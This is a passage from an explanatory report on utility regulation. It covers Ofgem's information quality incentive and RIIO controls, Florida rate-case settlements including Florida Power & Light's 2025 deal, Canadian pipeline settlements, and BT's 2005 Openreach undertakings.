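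A company that expects to spend £120 million also does best by forecasting £120 million. With that forecast, it overspends by 10, bears 3 of that and receives 0.6, so it loses 2.4. If it forecasts 100 to look efficient, it overspends by 15, bears 6 and receives 2.5, so it loses 3.5. In each row, the company does best when its forecast equals its spending.

Each £1 million added to the forecast raises the allowance by £0.25 million and cuts the company's share by half a percentage point. Ofgem set the extra payment so that a company gains nothing by slightly changing an honest forecast. Each further £1 million of exaggeration costs the company 0.005 times the exaggeration so far, so exaggerating by £e million costs about £0.0025e² million in total. Small exaggerations therefore cost very little, with a total of £0.25 million for an exaggeration of £10 million, compared with £1 million for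 £20 million and £4 million for £40 million.

A company could also reject the whole price control, in which case Ofgem would refer the matter to the Competition Commission.

### What the companies forecast and spent

In 2004 the companies' forecasts totalled £5.8 billion, 11 per cent above PB Power's £5.2 billion. The two networks owned by Western Power Distribution matched their benchmarks and got the 40 per cent share. EDF's three networks were 22 per cent above theirs and got 29 per cent. EDF and ScottishPower, which had the largest gaps, asked during the review to remove some items from their forecasts. Ofgem found this encouraging, but removing items that did not belong in the comparison is weaker evidence of honesty than lowering the estimate for the same work. Ofgem said the real test would come over the next few years.

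Ofgem later used the IQI in all its energy network controls, including the eight-year controls known as RIIO-1, which began in 2013. By then, the allowance covered running costs as well as investment. When three of these controls were more than half over, Ofgem's workshop slides, *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), compared the companies' forecasts with what they by then expected to spend. The forecasts were 1 to 23 per cent higher, depending on the sector and group of companies.

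Ofgem acknowledged that some of the difference could reflect real savings. An honest company can also forecast too high if prices rise less than expected or planned work proves unnecessary. But an honest company should sometimes forecast too low as well, and these companies' forecasts were consistently too high, which was profitable for them. A surprise that affected every company might explain this, though it would have to affect both gas and electricity.

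The size of the underspend also varied a lot. In a BBC News report preserved by News Sniffer, local electricity distribution networks predicted that they would underspend by 3 per cent on average over the full eight years, while National Grid predicted 22 per cent for its transmission business. Ofgem could compare fourteen distribution networks, but there are only three onshore transmission companies.

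### The rule change after the forecasts were in

Ofgem changed the terms of its menu during the RIIO-1 control for electricity distribution, settled in 2014. It had said that only companies with forecasts below its benchmark would get an extra payment. After the business plans arrived, it cut its benchmarks to reflect expected input prices and savings from smarter grids. None of the companies still under review then qualified for an extra payment, so Ofgem raised the break-even point from 100 to 102.9 per cent of the benchmark. This cost consumers about £290 million.

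British Gas, which supplies energy over these networks, supported the IQI but appealed against the change. It argued that a reward announced after companies had submitted their forecasts could not improve those forecasts, and that companies would expect similar leniency next time. The Competition and Markets Authority, which decided the appeal in *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015), accepted that paying every company the same extra amount does not change which forecast earns a company the most. But it also reasoned that unexpected changes can affect whether companies trust the next menu, and Ofgem had already surprised them by cutting the benchmarks. It ruled that Ofgem was not wrong to make some adjustment, and treated its size as a separate question.

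### The dispute over profits

In July 2017 the charity Citizens Advice argued in *Energy Consumers’ Missing Billions* that the networks were being overpaid by £7.5 billion over eight years. The report reviewed five of Ofgem's decisions and found that each had considerably favoured the companies. Utility Week's *Networks set to pocket £7.5bn in ‘unjustified profits’* reported the charity's estimate that the networks' profit margins averaged 19 per cent. Morgan Wild of Citizens Advice blamed the negotiation, in which companies know more about their costs than Ofgem does and can afford expensive lobbyists and consultants.

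The industry rejected the figure. Energy Networks Association's *Energy networks respond to Citizens Advice research on utility regulation* called the method incorrect and said the findings contradicted a 2015 Competition and Markets Authority ruling on the cost of debt. When Citizens Advice later published estimates covering several industries, Ofgem said it did not agree with them either, according to Credit Strategy's *Utilities and telecoms customers overcharged*.

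The National Audit Office, which audits public bodies for Parliament, reached a smaller figure for electricity alone, estimating that consumers could have saved £800 million if Ofgem had used up-to-date evidence to set returns. Its *Electricity networks* (2020) found that the companies expected to earn their shareholders an average of 9 per cent a year above inflation, compared with historical returns of 5 to 6 per cent for British companies. New Power's *National Audit Office* adds that Ofgem had been too concerned with staying consistent with its earlier decisions. Ofgem had intended returns to range from 2.5 per cent for the worst performer to 10.5 per cent for the best, but three of the nine companies were forecasting about 10 per cent.

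Rewards for beating performance targets also contributed 1.5 percentage points of the 9 per cent, according to ICON's *Ofgem regulations force consumers to pay higher prices for longer*, a summary of the audit. Networks were already beating the targets for preventing power cuts before the control began. British Gas had challenged those targets for electricity distribution in its 2015 appeal and lost, because the Competition and Markets Authority saw no evidence that they would systematically reward companies for not improving.

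The IQI's extra payments explain little of these profits. In the 2014 distribution decision, three groups of companies were due rewards totalling £42.6 million and two were due penalties totalling £45.7 million, so the payments roughly cancelled out. The IQI could still have raised profits by failing to prevent inflated allowances. But the £800 million came from the rate of return, and a better menu would not have corrected that, because Ofgem already had market evidence on the rate and gave it too little weight. Complaints about profits also continued after the scheme ended. Citizens Advice's *Energy network companies pocket £4 billion in excess profits from cost-of-living crisis* attributed the excess profits under the next set of controls to inflation and borrowing costs.

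### Why honesty did not always pay

The matrix rewards honesty only if the company cannot influence the benchmark, but in practice companies could. PB Power made three main visits to each company in 2004 and held long discussions with them afterwards. In the 2014 decision, Ofgem built its benchmarks largely from the companies' own submissions. When Ofgem proposed to drop the IQI, it conceded in its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) that its forecast was "not wholly independent" and that a company might accept a penalty to win a higher allowance.

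Under the 2004 matrix, a company could gain from inflating its forecast if doing so raised the consultants' benchmark even slightly. Suppose a company expects to spend £100 million but forecasts £110 million, and this persuades the consultants to raise the benchmark from £100 million to £105 million. Its forecast is now about 105 per cent of the benchmark, so the matrix gives it an allowance of about £111.6 million and 37.5 per cent of any underspend. It keeps about £4.3 million of its underspend and receives an extra £2.2 million, for a total of £6.5 million. An honest forecast would have earned it £4.5 million. Even if the benchmark rose by only £1 million, the company would earn slightly more than that, about £4.7 million.

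The penalty for exaggerating was also too small. In the workshop slides, Ofgem calculated that under the matrix for gas distribution, a company that would spend £85 million would lose only £0.3 million by forecasting £105 million. Ofgem considered a stronger version that raised this loss to £2 million, but a company exaggerating by £10 million would still profit if the benchmark moved by slightly more than £1 million. Larger penalties could not have made the scheme work without a more independent benchmark.

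Ofgem also thought that companies might care more about avoiding losses than about making the most money on average. The 2004 matrix let such companies protect themselves at little cost. A company expecting to spend £100 million could forecast £110 million and give up only about £0.2 million if it did spend £100 million. If its costs rose to £120 million, it would lose £2.7 million instead of £3.5 million. The scheme was also complex, and the staff who prepared forecasts had to understand it and have a reason to follow it. Ofgem had seen no evidence that companies tied staff pay to accurate forecasts.

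There was a reasonable case for keeping the IQI. Under the 2014 matrix, a company that expected to spend its benchmark of 100 gained 1.7 by forecasting honestly and lost 0.6 by forecasting 130. Without the extra payment, it would have gained nothing by forecasting honestly and 3.4 by forecasting 130. Distribution companies also told the Competition and Markets Authority that their revised plans were £743 million lower than their first ones, though Ofgem had refused to approve the first plans early, which may explain much of the reduction.

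When Ofgem consulted on the future of the IQI, one network said that it had produced better outcomes than having no incentive, and some respondents said that it would have worked better if Ofgem had shared the design earlier. Nobody could observe what the companies would have forecast without it. The case is therefore stronger evidence against Ofgem's application of menu theory than against the theory itself. The main problem was the benchmark, and the small penalties made that problem worse.

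### What replaced it, and what Ofwat did

In May 2019 Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* replaced the IQI for transmission and gas distribution. A company's share of savings now depended on how confidently Ofgem could estimate its costs independently. In an example from the consultation, a company had £1 billion of costs. Ofgem could estimate half of them with high confidence, which earned a 50 per cent share, but not the other half, which earned 15 per cent. The company's overall share was the average, 32.5 per cent. This method limits what a company can gain from an inflated forecast that Ofgem cannot check. Two network companies objected that it also weakens the motive to save in uncertain areas, where management effort might achieve the most.

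Ofgem had also considered copying Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. Ofwat had used menus in its 2009 and 2014 price reviews, then adopted a simpler scheme for 2019. A water company that forecast 10 per cent above Ofwat's benchmark kept 40 per cent of any underspend and bore 60 per cent of any overspend. One that forecast 20 per cent below the benchmark kept 65 per cent of any underspend and bore 50 per cent of any overspend. There was no extra payment, so if the benchmark was fixed, every company did best by submitting the lowest forecast, whatever it expected to spend. The scheme encouraged ambitious forecasts but did not separate low-cost companies from high-cost ones. A company could still avoid submitting a low forecast for fear that Ofwat would use it to cut the company's allowance, which is a form of the ratchet effect.

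Ofgem's other replacement was a Business Plan Incentive, which rewards or penalises the plan as a whole. Northern Gas Networks' *BPI incentives at the RIIO GD3* (2025) quotes Ofgem saying it developed this incentive "to overcome information asymmetries". In the latest round, Ofgem's *RIIO 3 Final Determinations overview* (2025) lists three stages of assessment, covering minimum requirements, costs and quality. The consultancy Oxera (2025) reports that six of the eight companies earned rewards, and that no reward or penalty exceeded 0.118 percentage points of return on equity. Ofgem allowed 74 per cent of the companies' requested baseline spending in its draft decision and 85 per cent in its final one.

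## Utility rate settlements in Florida and Canada

Ofgem judged the companies' forecasts against a benchmark that the companies could influence. American states that regulate electricity, gas and telephone monopolies rely more on the companies' opponents, who have a legal right to see company documents and question company witnesses under oath. The opponents often then negotiate with the company, and the two sides ask the regulator to approve any agreement they reach, called a settlement or stipulation. Florida has used settlements for decades. Many cut customers' bills, but the state's consumer advocate is trying to overturn a recent one.

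### How a rate case works

A rate case decides what a utility may charge. The regulator works out how much revenue the company needs to cover its reasonable costs and to pay shareholders a fair return on the money they have invested. This return on equity is often the most valuable number in dispute. In Florida the regulator is the Public Service Commission, whose five members the governor appoints. Littlechild (2006), in *Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida*, describes the usual procedure, which has six main steps:

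1. **Filing.** The company applies for an increase, or the commission opens a review because it suspects that the company is earning too much.
2. **Intervention.** Customers, competitors and others with a substantial interest in the outcome join the case as parties.
3. **Discovery.** The parties demand documents and written answers from the company and question its witnesses under oath.
4. **Testimony.** Each side's experts file their evidence in writing, and the company replies to its critics.
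5. **Hearing.** Lawyers cross-examine the witnesses in front of the commissioners.
6. **Order.** The commission decides on the evidence in the record, and the losers can appeal to the state's Supreme Court.

Settlements usually come after the written testimony and before the hearing. Florida schedules the hearing for about five months after a case begins. The parties tend to negotiate seriously in the fourth month, and they have sometimes settled the night before the hearing. By then each side has seen the other's evidence and can guess what the commission would decide. If the talks fail, the hearing goes ahead.

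Discovery helps customers only if someone has the time and money to use it. In 1974, when rates were rising steeply, Florida created the Office of Public Counsel to represent the public before the commission. The Public Counsel can use every form of discovery, see the commission's files and appeal its decisions. In the early 2000s the office had about 15 staff and $2.5 million a year, roughly a tenth of the commission's budget. It hired outside experts for each case.

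Before the Public Counsel's office existed, the commission's staff and the companies negotiated many settlements. Other parties seldom took part, nobody signed a document, and the result appeared only as an amount in a later order. Once the Public Counsel became involved, the parties began putting their agreements in writing.

### What the settlements of 1976 to 2002 achieved

Littlechild, Britain's first electricity regulator, examined 233 Florida decisions from 1976 to 2002 on the revenues of electricity, gas and telephone companies. In 93 of them, the commission reviewed whether a company earned too much. The Public Counsel and the company settled 29 of these reviews (31 per cent), which produced 77 per cent of the total reduction in rates. The Public Counsel rarely settled when a company had asked for an increase.

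| Type of case | Number | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings review, settled with the Public Counsel | 29 | Reduction of $49.6 million |
| Earnings review, not settled with the Public Counsel | 64 | Reduction of $6.7 million |
| Request for an increase, settled with the Public Counsel | 6 | Increase of $2.9 million (35% of the request) |
| Request for an increase, not settled with the Public Counsel | 76 | Increase of $31.5 million (52% of the request) |

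The average reduction was therefore about seven times as large in settled earnings reviews, but settling did not necessarily cause the whole difference. The Public Counsel had a small staff and good reason to concentrate on cases with the most money at stake, and it also wanted to be associated with good news. Littlechild predicted from these motives that settlements would be more common where reductions were large. The figures would therefore look the same even if the commission would have ordered every one of those reductions itself. Similarly, the Public Counsel may have settled requests for increases only where the company had a weak case.

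The comparison is also sensitive to a single case. In 1988 the Public Counsel and the telephone company Southern Bell tried to settle and failed. The commission then ordered a permanent reduction of $227 million and a one-time reduction of $249 million, the largest it had ever ordered. Without Southern Bell, the average reduction would be about $2.2 million in the unsettled reviews and more than twenty times that in the settled ones. Yet this case is the best evidence that the commission could impose a very large reduction without the company's agreement.

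To better judge what the settlements caused, Littlechild (2007), in *The Bird in Hand*, examined the electricity settlements individually, comparing their terms with the commission's earlier decisions, its staff's recommendations and the parties' opening positions. He concluded that they had reduced electricity revenues by over $3 billion, and that about three quarters of this reduction might never have happened without them. The three-quarters estimate rests on his informed judgement of what the commission would otherwise have done, so it is stronger evidence than the averages but not a measurement. In a separate study of American rate cases from the 1980s, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators allowed utilities lower returns when a consumer advocate took part. This supports the value of an advocate, but the study did not compare settlements with hearings.

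Settling cases did mean losing some analysis. The talks were confidential, so nobody outside them could see what each side had given up. Commission staff normally published their own views on settlements, but they became less forthcoming after the commission reacted impatiently to their reservations about a 1999 agreement with Florida Power & Light (FPL), the state's largest electricity company. The commission approved almost everything the parties put to it. Littlechild found only one exception, a 1989 telephone refund that would have come partly from other companies' revenues. The commission approved the rest of that settlement after the parties removed that part.

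### Why the companies agreed

Companies accepted lower rates partly because a settlement, unlike a commission order, could include a promise by the customers' representatives not to ask for a new review for several years. Under ordinary regulation, the commission could open a review as soon as a company's profits rose, which created a ratchet effect. The company could also promise not to ask for a rate increase. The commission has held that it cannot enforce such a promise by a company when it decides a case itself.

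The electricity industry moved almost entirely to these longer agreements. All 20 cases between 1976 and 1985 over base rates, which cover power stations and lines but not fuel, went through the traditional process. Between 1996 and 2005 there were only 10 cases, and the parties settled all but one. The settlements began to fix prices for three or four years at a time, whereas a traditional decision might last only one.

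Many settlements also replaced limits on profit with revenue sharing, in which customers receive part of any revenue above an agreed level. Suppose a company cuts its costs by $10 million a year. Under a profit cap it might have to refund the money, but under revenue sharing it keeps all of it until the agreement ends, because its revenue has not changed. This resembles the fixed-price contract that Laffont and Tirole recommended for efficient firms. In its 1999 settlement, FPL cut its rates by $350 million a year, and over the next three years it returned another $218 million through revenue sharing.

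The companies also gained more flexible accounting, which let them choose when to recognise some costs. Large industrial customers sometimes benefited more than others from how a settlement distributed its reductions, though Littlechild thought the others had probably still gained overall.

### The Florida Power & Light settlement of 2025

In February 2025 FPL asked to raise its base rates by $1.545 billion in 2026 and another $927 million in 2027, with a return on equity of 11.9 per cent. The Public Counsel, Floridians Against Increased Rates, and a coalition of community and environmental groups opposed the request. According to the Florida Office of Public Counsel's *Joint Motion to Approve Customer Majority Parties' Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2025), these opponents sent over 1,000 questions and requests for documents and conducted most of the 35 depositions (interviews under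 oath before a hearing).

Their questioning exposed weaknesses in the company's case. FPL's expert on returns had averaged the results of several financial models, one of which gave 15.63 per cent, almost five points above the next highest. According to a brief by the Florida Office of Public Counsel (2025), he redid the analysis after the Office's expert criticised this result, and the figure fell to 12.53 per cent. The same averaging method would then have supported a return of 11.3 per cent, but he still recommended 11.9.

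At about four o'clock on Friday 8 August, with the hearing due to start on Monday, FPL announced an agreement in principle with other parties. The commission postponed the hearing over the Public Counsel's objection, and the company filed the full agreement on 20 August. The other signatories included associations of industrial companies and retailers, Walmart, petrol station chains, operators of electric vehicle chargers, federal agencies and one clean-energy group. By the Public Counsel's account, the customers who signed had done much less discovery than those who did not, and only on subjects that concerned them, so they knew less about the company's case.

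On 26 August the opponents filed their own settlement. The table compares the three proposals, using the opponents' estimates for the four-year totals and monthly bills.

| | FPL's request | FPL's settlement | Opponents' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | 11.9% | 10.95% | 10.6% |
| Base-rate increase in 2026 | $1,545 million | $945 million | $867 million |
| Further increase in 2027 | $927 million | $705 million | $403 million |
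| Total collected over four years | $9.8 billion | $6.9 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Monthly base charge for a typical home, 2026 | $92.77 | $89.17 | $86.25 |
| Monthly base charge for a small business, 2026 | $103.00 | $110.67 | $96.31 |

The four-year totals are much larger than the yearly increases because customers pay the 2026 increase in all four years and the 2027 increase in three. The totals also include later charges for solar plants and batteries.

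FPL rejected the rival proposal. Its spokesman said it was "like settling with yourself", since the groups behind it were already on the same side (Ritchie, 2025, *Public counsel, groups opposing Florida rate hike settlement file their own deal*). The opponents replied that no court had ever required the utility to be a party to a settlement. But without FPL's agreement, their proposal lacked the main advantage of the older settlements, a promise from the company in return.

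### Who gained from the deal

Several of the large customers who accepted a return of 10.95 per cent in the settlement had earlier argued for a lower one. The federal agencies' expert had recommended 9.5 per cent and Walmart's expert 9.78 per cent, and the industrial users had wanted no more than 10.5 per cent. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot say exactly why these customers agreed, but the commission staff's summary in *Petition for rate increase by Florida Power & Light Company* (Cicchetti, Ballinger and colleagues, 2025) lists terms that favoured some of them.

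Some businesses let FPL cut off their supply during shortages in exchange for a monthly credit of $8.76 per kilowatt. FPL originally proposed reducing the credit to $6.22, which it said was necessary to keep the scheme cost-effective. The settlement instead raised it to $9.75, adding about $31 million to other charges in 2026. According to the staff, customers in general would be subsidising the scheme at any credit above $9.24. The opponents' proposal would have left the credit at $8.76.

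Opponents estimate that small businesses would pay a higher base charge under the settlement than under FPL's original request, even though the company would collect far less in total. For a particular group of customers, a shift in costs between groups can matter as much as the overall increase.

Households got some concessions. The settlement limited their increase to 95 per cent of the average, provided $15 million to help people who had trouble paying, and stopped FPL from disconnecting customers for non-payment in extreme heat or cold. But it also raised the minimum monthly bill from $25 to $30.

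The headline reduction also overstates what customers saved. The staff noted that customers would still pay part of the amount cut from the 2027 increase through a separate charge for new solar plants. Customers' share of the gains from FPL's trading and asset-management programme, worth up to $90.5 million a year, would also go into base revenue instead of reducing their fuel charges. A company chooses its own opening request, so the amount by which a settlement falls short of that request is a poor measure of whether the final price is fair.

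### Why the commission approved it

Even with a settlement, the commission held a hearing in October 2025. It heard from 52 witnesses over nine days and considered both the original request and the settlement. If it had rejected the settlement, it would then have decided the original case, which had 130 separate issues.

On 20 November the commissioners approved the settlement unanimously, despite reservations. Andrew Fay spoke of "heartburn" over parts of it (WUSF, 2025). Ritchie (2025), in *PSC unanimously approves Florida Power & Light rate hike settlement*, reported that some commissioners were concerned that the Public Counsel had not signed, and that Art Graham called it "not the dream settlement". According to CBS News, Gabriella Passidomo Smith said she did not love the return on equity but could not judge it in isolation, and was satisfied that it met the legal standard when considered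 with the rest of the agreement.

Florida law asks the commission to judge a settlement as a whole, so the parties can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another, which often makes agreement possible. It also makes a weak term harder to challenge, because the commission can approve the settlement without finding that term reasonable. For example, the parties had submitted five studies of what it cost to serve each group of customers, and the settlement's allocation of costs between the groups followed none of them. In the Florida Public Service Commission's *Order Granting Customer Majority Parties' Joint Request for Oral Argument* (2026), the commission answered that a negotiated result need not match any single study and that this one fell within the range of all five.

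The opponents also challenged an accounting reserve of about $1.45 billion, most of it money that customers had already paid towards FPL's future taxes. The company can draw on the reserve to raise its reported earnings when they would otherwise be too low. FPL argued that this would let it avoid asking for general rate increases in 2028 and 2029. The Public Counsel objected that customers would have to pay the same taxes again later. Experts on both sides agreed that the reserve would make FPL's earnings more stable and its business less risky, which is normally a reason for a lower return.

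The settlement estimated that $153.5 million of the reserve was left over from an earlier scheme. After the hearing, FPL's earnings reports led the opponents to believe the true amount was at least double that, and perhaps triple. The commission refused to consider the reports because they had not existed when it voted, and because the case would never end if it were reopened for each monthly report. The rule is reasonable for running a hearing, but it can let an estimate that favours the company stand if the facts emerge only after approval.

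Florida Power & Light (FPL) defended the agreement in *Florida regulators approve FPL rate agreement that keeps customer bills low* (2025), citing investments needed for the state's growth and bills well below the national average. It told the commission that it needed the return to keep its credit strong, and one of its witnesses pointed to a credit downgrade that followed its 2010 rate case. In its brief, the Public Counsel dismissed the prospect of another downgrade as speculation and noted that regulators had allowed comparable companies an average return of about 9.8 per cent since 2023. By its figures, each percentage point of return costs FPL's customers about $500 million a year, so the difference between 10.95 and 10.6 per cent alone costs them about $175 million.

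### What the courts have allowed

The Florida Supreme Court has upheld several non-unanimous settlements, meaning settlements that some parties to the case oppose. In 2004 it upheld a 2002 agreement that FPL had reached with the Public Counsel and other parties over the opposition of an association of hospitals. FPL later settled its 2012 rate case with the hospitals, industrial customers and federal agencies, and the Public Counsel appealed. The court ruled in 2014 that the commission could approve a settlement without the Public Counsel's consent.

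The 2014 ruling weakened the Public Counsel's bargaining position, because a company that finds the Public Counsel's demands too high can try to settle with other customers instead. The Public Counsel still joined FPL's 2021 settlement, which set a return of 10.6 per cent, and more recently agreed with the company on the cost of repairs after three hurricanes. T&D World's *Florida regulators approve final FPL storm recovery costs for 2024 hurricanes* reported that FPL would recover $1.125 billion, down from an earlier estimate of $1.2 billion.

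The Florida Supreme Court does require the commission to explain its decisions. In 2023 it sent back the approval of the 2021 settlement because the commission had not given adequate reasons. The commission wrote a longer explanation without changing its decision, and the court accepted it in July 2025. In *Florida Rising, Inc. v. Florida Public Service Commission*, the court said it would check only whether evidence supported the commission's facts and whether the commission's reasoning connected those facts to its decision. The court upheld a solar programme even though the commission's staff had concluded that the programme's rates might unduly favour some customers.

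The Public Counsel, Floridians Against Increased Rates and the community and environmental groups have all appealed the approval of the 2025 settlement to the same court. The Public Counsel has asked the judges to reverse the approval, as Carroll (2026) reported on 18 November 2026 in *Fla. agency asks Supreme Court to overturn FPL rate hike*. It argues that business elites made a lucrative deal for themselves at the expense of households and small firms, according to Meszaros (2026) in *Florida consumer advocate challenges FPL's historic $7 billion rate hike*. The 2014 ruling is a serious obstacle for the appeal. The Public Counsel's best answer may be that the court in 2023 described it as the representative of all FPL's customers, which raises the question of whom the other signatories represented.

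### Was the commission captured?

The case satisfies only part of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. The United States Supreme Court has set a legal standard for the public interest by holding that a utility should earn about as much as businesses with similar risks. A return more than a percentage point above the recent average looks like a shift from that standard towards what FPL wanted. FPL would argue that its growth and exposure to hurricanes make it riskier than other utilities, but at least four of the companies its own expert used for comparison also face hurricanes.

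The test also requires evidence that the industry's actions caused the shift. FPL sought a high return, but there is no evidence here that it did anything more than argue its case to the commissioners. A simpler explanation is that the law allowed the company to choose which customers to bargain with, and the commission gave weight to their agreement. If there was capture, it was the weak kind, since even the Public Counsel wanted a different regulated price rather than an end to price regulation.

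### Canadian pipelines and a predictable fallback

In Florida, the Public Counsel's expert recommended that the commission set a return of 9.2 per cent, 2.7 points below the figure from FPL's expert. Each point was worth $500 million a year, so the two sides were about $1.35 billion a year apart on this issue alone.

A gap between the two sides' expectations can prevent a settlement even when both would like to avoid a hearing. Suppose a hearing would cost each side $5 million, and the company expects the regulator to grant it $100 million. The company will then settle for anything above $95 million. If its customers expect the regulator to grant only $80 million, they will offer at most $85 million, and no deal is possible. If both sides expect $90 million, any settlement between $85 million and $95 million leaves both better off than a hearing would.

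Canada's National Energy Board, which regulated pipelines that crossed provincial borders, made its decisions easier to predict in the 1990s. It had previously held frequent hearings on the tolls that pipeline companies charged to carry oil and gas, and the return on equity was often disputed. Joseph Doucet and Stephen Littlechild described the results of the change in *Negotiated Settlements and the National Energy Board in Canada* (2006).

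In 1994 the board made settlement easier by revising its guidelines for negotiated settlements. The parties had to give everyone with an interest a fair chance to take part, and they had to publish enough information for the board to judge whether the result was reasonable. If they met these conditions and nobody objected, the board could approve the agreement without a full hearing.

In 1995 the board adopted a standard formula for the return on equity of the main pipelines. It set the return at 12.25 per cent for that year, three percentage points above the expected interest rate on long-term government bonds. Each year after that, the return would change by three quarters of any change in the expected bond rate. If that rate fell from 9.25 to 8.25 per cent, for example, the return would fall from 12.25 to 11.5 per cent. Anyone could do this calculation, so neither side could hope to win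 a much better return by insisting on a hearing.

Settlements largely replaced hearings over the following years. Once the return was decided, the companies and their customers could bargain over how the pipelines were run. They agreed on tolls for several years at a time and shared any savings. Some agreements also covered the quality of service and the information the company would provide. Interprovincial Pipe Line, the oil pipeline company later renamed Enbridge, made a five-year agreement like this in 1995. The board had the power to lower tolls but not to make the parties give up their right to ask for a change. Littlechild's paper on Florida concludes that the parties in both places used settlements to reach outcomes they preferred to what the regulator would have decided, and not just to avoid the cost of a hearing.

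As in Florida, nobody can observe what hearings would have produced in those years. Companies and customers repeatedly chose to settle, which is good evidence that both expected to gain, but weaker evidence about the effects on anyone outside the negotiations. Pipeline customers are mostly oil and gas producers and gas distributors, which can afford their own experts and lawyers. Canada's experience is therefore most relevant where everyone who bears the cost can bargain for themselves.

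A predictable fallback also has to remain acceptable to both sides. The return that the formula allowed fell as interest rates fell. In 2001 TransCanada, the largest gas pipeline company, asked the board to abandon the formula because it considered the return too low. The board refused in 2002 but raised the share of the company's capital that could earn the equity return from 30 to 33 per cent. The board dropped the formula in 2009, after the financial crisis had pushed government bond rates down but made it more expensive for companies to raise money.

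## Telecom undertakings in Britain and Australia

Canada's pipeline companies and their customers bargained as sellers and buyers. Telephone companies were in a more awkward position once governments opened their markets to competition, because many of their wholesale customers were also their rivals. BT in Britain and Telstra in Australia, both former state monopolies, owned the copper wires between local telephone exchanges and people's homes. Few rivals could afford to lay their own wires, so most had to rent them from BT or Telstra while trying to win those companies' customers.

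A regulator can cap what a network owner charges rivals for access, but it is much harder to tell whether the owner gives them slower repairs or poorer information than its own retail arm. In both Britain and Australia, the network owner could offer an undertaking, which became binding once the regulator accepted it. Britain's regulator accepted undertakings in 2005 that reorganised BT, while Australia's repeatedly refused the terms Telstra proposed.

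### How BT could hold back its rivals

In its *Notice under Section 155(1) of the Enterprise Act 2002* (2005), Ofcom, the British communications regulator, suspected that rivals could hardly get lines elsewhere, so BT would lose little wholesale business by serving them badly, and BT's retail arm could pick up the rivals' dissatisfied customers. Ofcom examined five wholesale products that affected competition in markets with about 87 per cent of Britain's retail revenue from fixed-line telecoms.

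BT rejected many of its rivals' orders because the customer's address did not exactly match the one in its database. BT's retail staff could look up the address there, but rivals could not. For some products, rivals had to forecast their orders and faced penalties for errors, while BT's retail arm did not have to forecast. In some cases BT's own divisions could get faster repairs. Many of these differences were minor on their own, but Ofcom believed that together they made the rivals' products materially worse.

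Fixing such problems one at a time had been slow. In November 1999 Ofcom's predecessor, Oftel, ordered BT to offer local loop unbundling, which lets a rival rent the wire to a home and connect it to the rival's own equipment in the exchange. Five and a half years later, an adjudicator was still working with BT to fix problems with many important features of the service.

Ofcom could have pursued BT under competition law for each case of discrimination. But Ofcom admitted that it knew far less than BT, so it might struggle to detect and prove individual cases. In the meantime, BT could gain a lead in a new market. If Ofcom fixed one product, BT could shift the discrimination to another.

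### What BT offered to avoid an inquiry

Ofcom had another power that required much less proof. If it had reasonable grounds to suspect that something in a market was restricting competition, it could refer the market to the Competition Commission, which could in principle break up BT. Ofcom could instead accept undertakings from BT that dealt with the problem. BT therefore had a strong reason to offer good undertakings, even though Ofcom could not easily prove what BT had done.

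BT initially proposed a new compliance board and equal treatment for new products, and was willing to start moving older products to equal treatment in 2006 and finish by 2010. Ofcom called this a significant step forward but said its value would depend on the detail, which it then worked through with BT and other companies. It published the resulting undertakings for comment in June 2005 and accepted a final set that September, according to its *Final statements on the Strategic Review of Telecommunications* (2005). This process let BT's rivals point out gaps that Ofcom might have missed.

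BT's central promise was equivalence of inputs, which meant supplying a specified list of wholesale products to its own retail operations at the same price, on the same terms and timescales, and through the same systems as to everyone else. The list covered unbundled lines, wholesale telephone lines and BT's main wholesale broadband product, each with a deadline. It left out some older leased lines that Ofcom expected newer technology to replace. For these, BT promised only to be more open about what it supplied to itself and to make reasonable efforts to fix any differences.

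BT also put its local network and about 30,000 staff into a new division, later named Openreach. The division had its own offices, brand and accounts, and its managers' bonuses depended on the division's performance instead of the whole group's. Its chief executive reported to BT's chief executive but did not sit on BT's operating committee. Outside the division, only named people in BT could know its commercial plans.

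Finally, BT created an Equality of Access Board to check that it kept these promises. A non-executive BT director chaired the board, but most members were independent. They included Sir Bryan Carsberg, the first head of Oftel, according to slides by Furmston (2026), who headed the office that supported the board. The board could not set BT's policy, but it could investigate and obtain information from inside the company, and it reported any breaches to Ofcom.

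### How equivalence exposed discrimination

Suppose that before 2005 BT processed its retail arm's orders in five days and a rival's in ten, using separate systems. Ofcom would have had to discover both figures and decide whether the difference had a good technical reason. Under equivalence, having a separate system was itself a breach. A rival could complain without knowing BT's costs or motives. It only needed to know that BT's retail staff could do something its own staff could not. BT's retail arm had to use the same system as its rivals, so it would also suffer if BT slowed that system down.

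Equivalence therefore allowed Ofcom to ask whether BT's retail arm and its rivals were getting the same service, instead of whether each service was as good as BT could reasonably make it, which Ofcom had struggled to judge. Rivals and the compliance board could help check whether the service was the same.

Equal prices were a weaker protection. If Openreach raised the rent on a line by £1 a month, a rival would be £1 worse off. BT's retail arm would also pay £1 more, but Openreach would receive it, so the group would break even. Rivals later made a similar complaint about the wholesale price of faster broadband. Ofcom responded with a test of whether BT left enough margin between its wholesale and retail prices for others to compete.

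### What happened to competition and service

BT's rivals took up unbundled lines quickly after 2005. Comms Business' *Broadband competition reaches 7 million milestone* reports that they had 123,000 when BT gave the undertakings and later more than 7 million, and that companies other than BT came to supply over 70 per cent of broadband lines. The table combines figures from that report, Furmston, Digital TV Europe's *UK reaches six million unbundled lines* and Ofcom's next major review, *Making communications work for everyone* (2016).

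| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unbundled lines | 123,000 (September 2005) | 6.4 million (2009), then over 7 million |
| Households and small businesses with broadband | 37% (September 2005) | 65% (at six million unbundled lines) |
| Repairs of unbundled lines completed on time | 60% (2012/13) | 76% (late 2015) |
| Repairs of wholesale telephone lines completed on time | 68% (2012/13) | 75% (late 2015) |
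| Average wait for a new business Ethernet line | 40 working days (2011) | 46 working days (2014) |

The rise in broadband use is weak evidence that the undertakings worked, because connections had already grown from about 100,000 in 2000 to 8 million by June 2005. The growth of unbundling is better evidence, since rivals had made little use of it in the years after Oftel's order. But the adjudicator was already working on the faults in the service, so the undertakings may not explain all of that growth. Digital TV Europe reported Ofcom's view that unbundling had also driven prices down, and in 2016 Ofcom found that overall prices had fallen in real terms.

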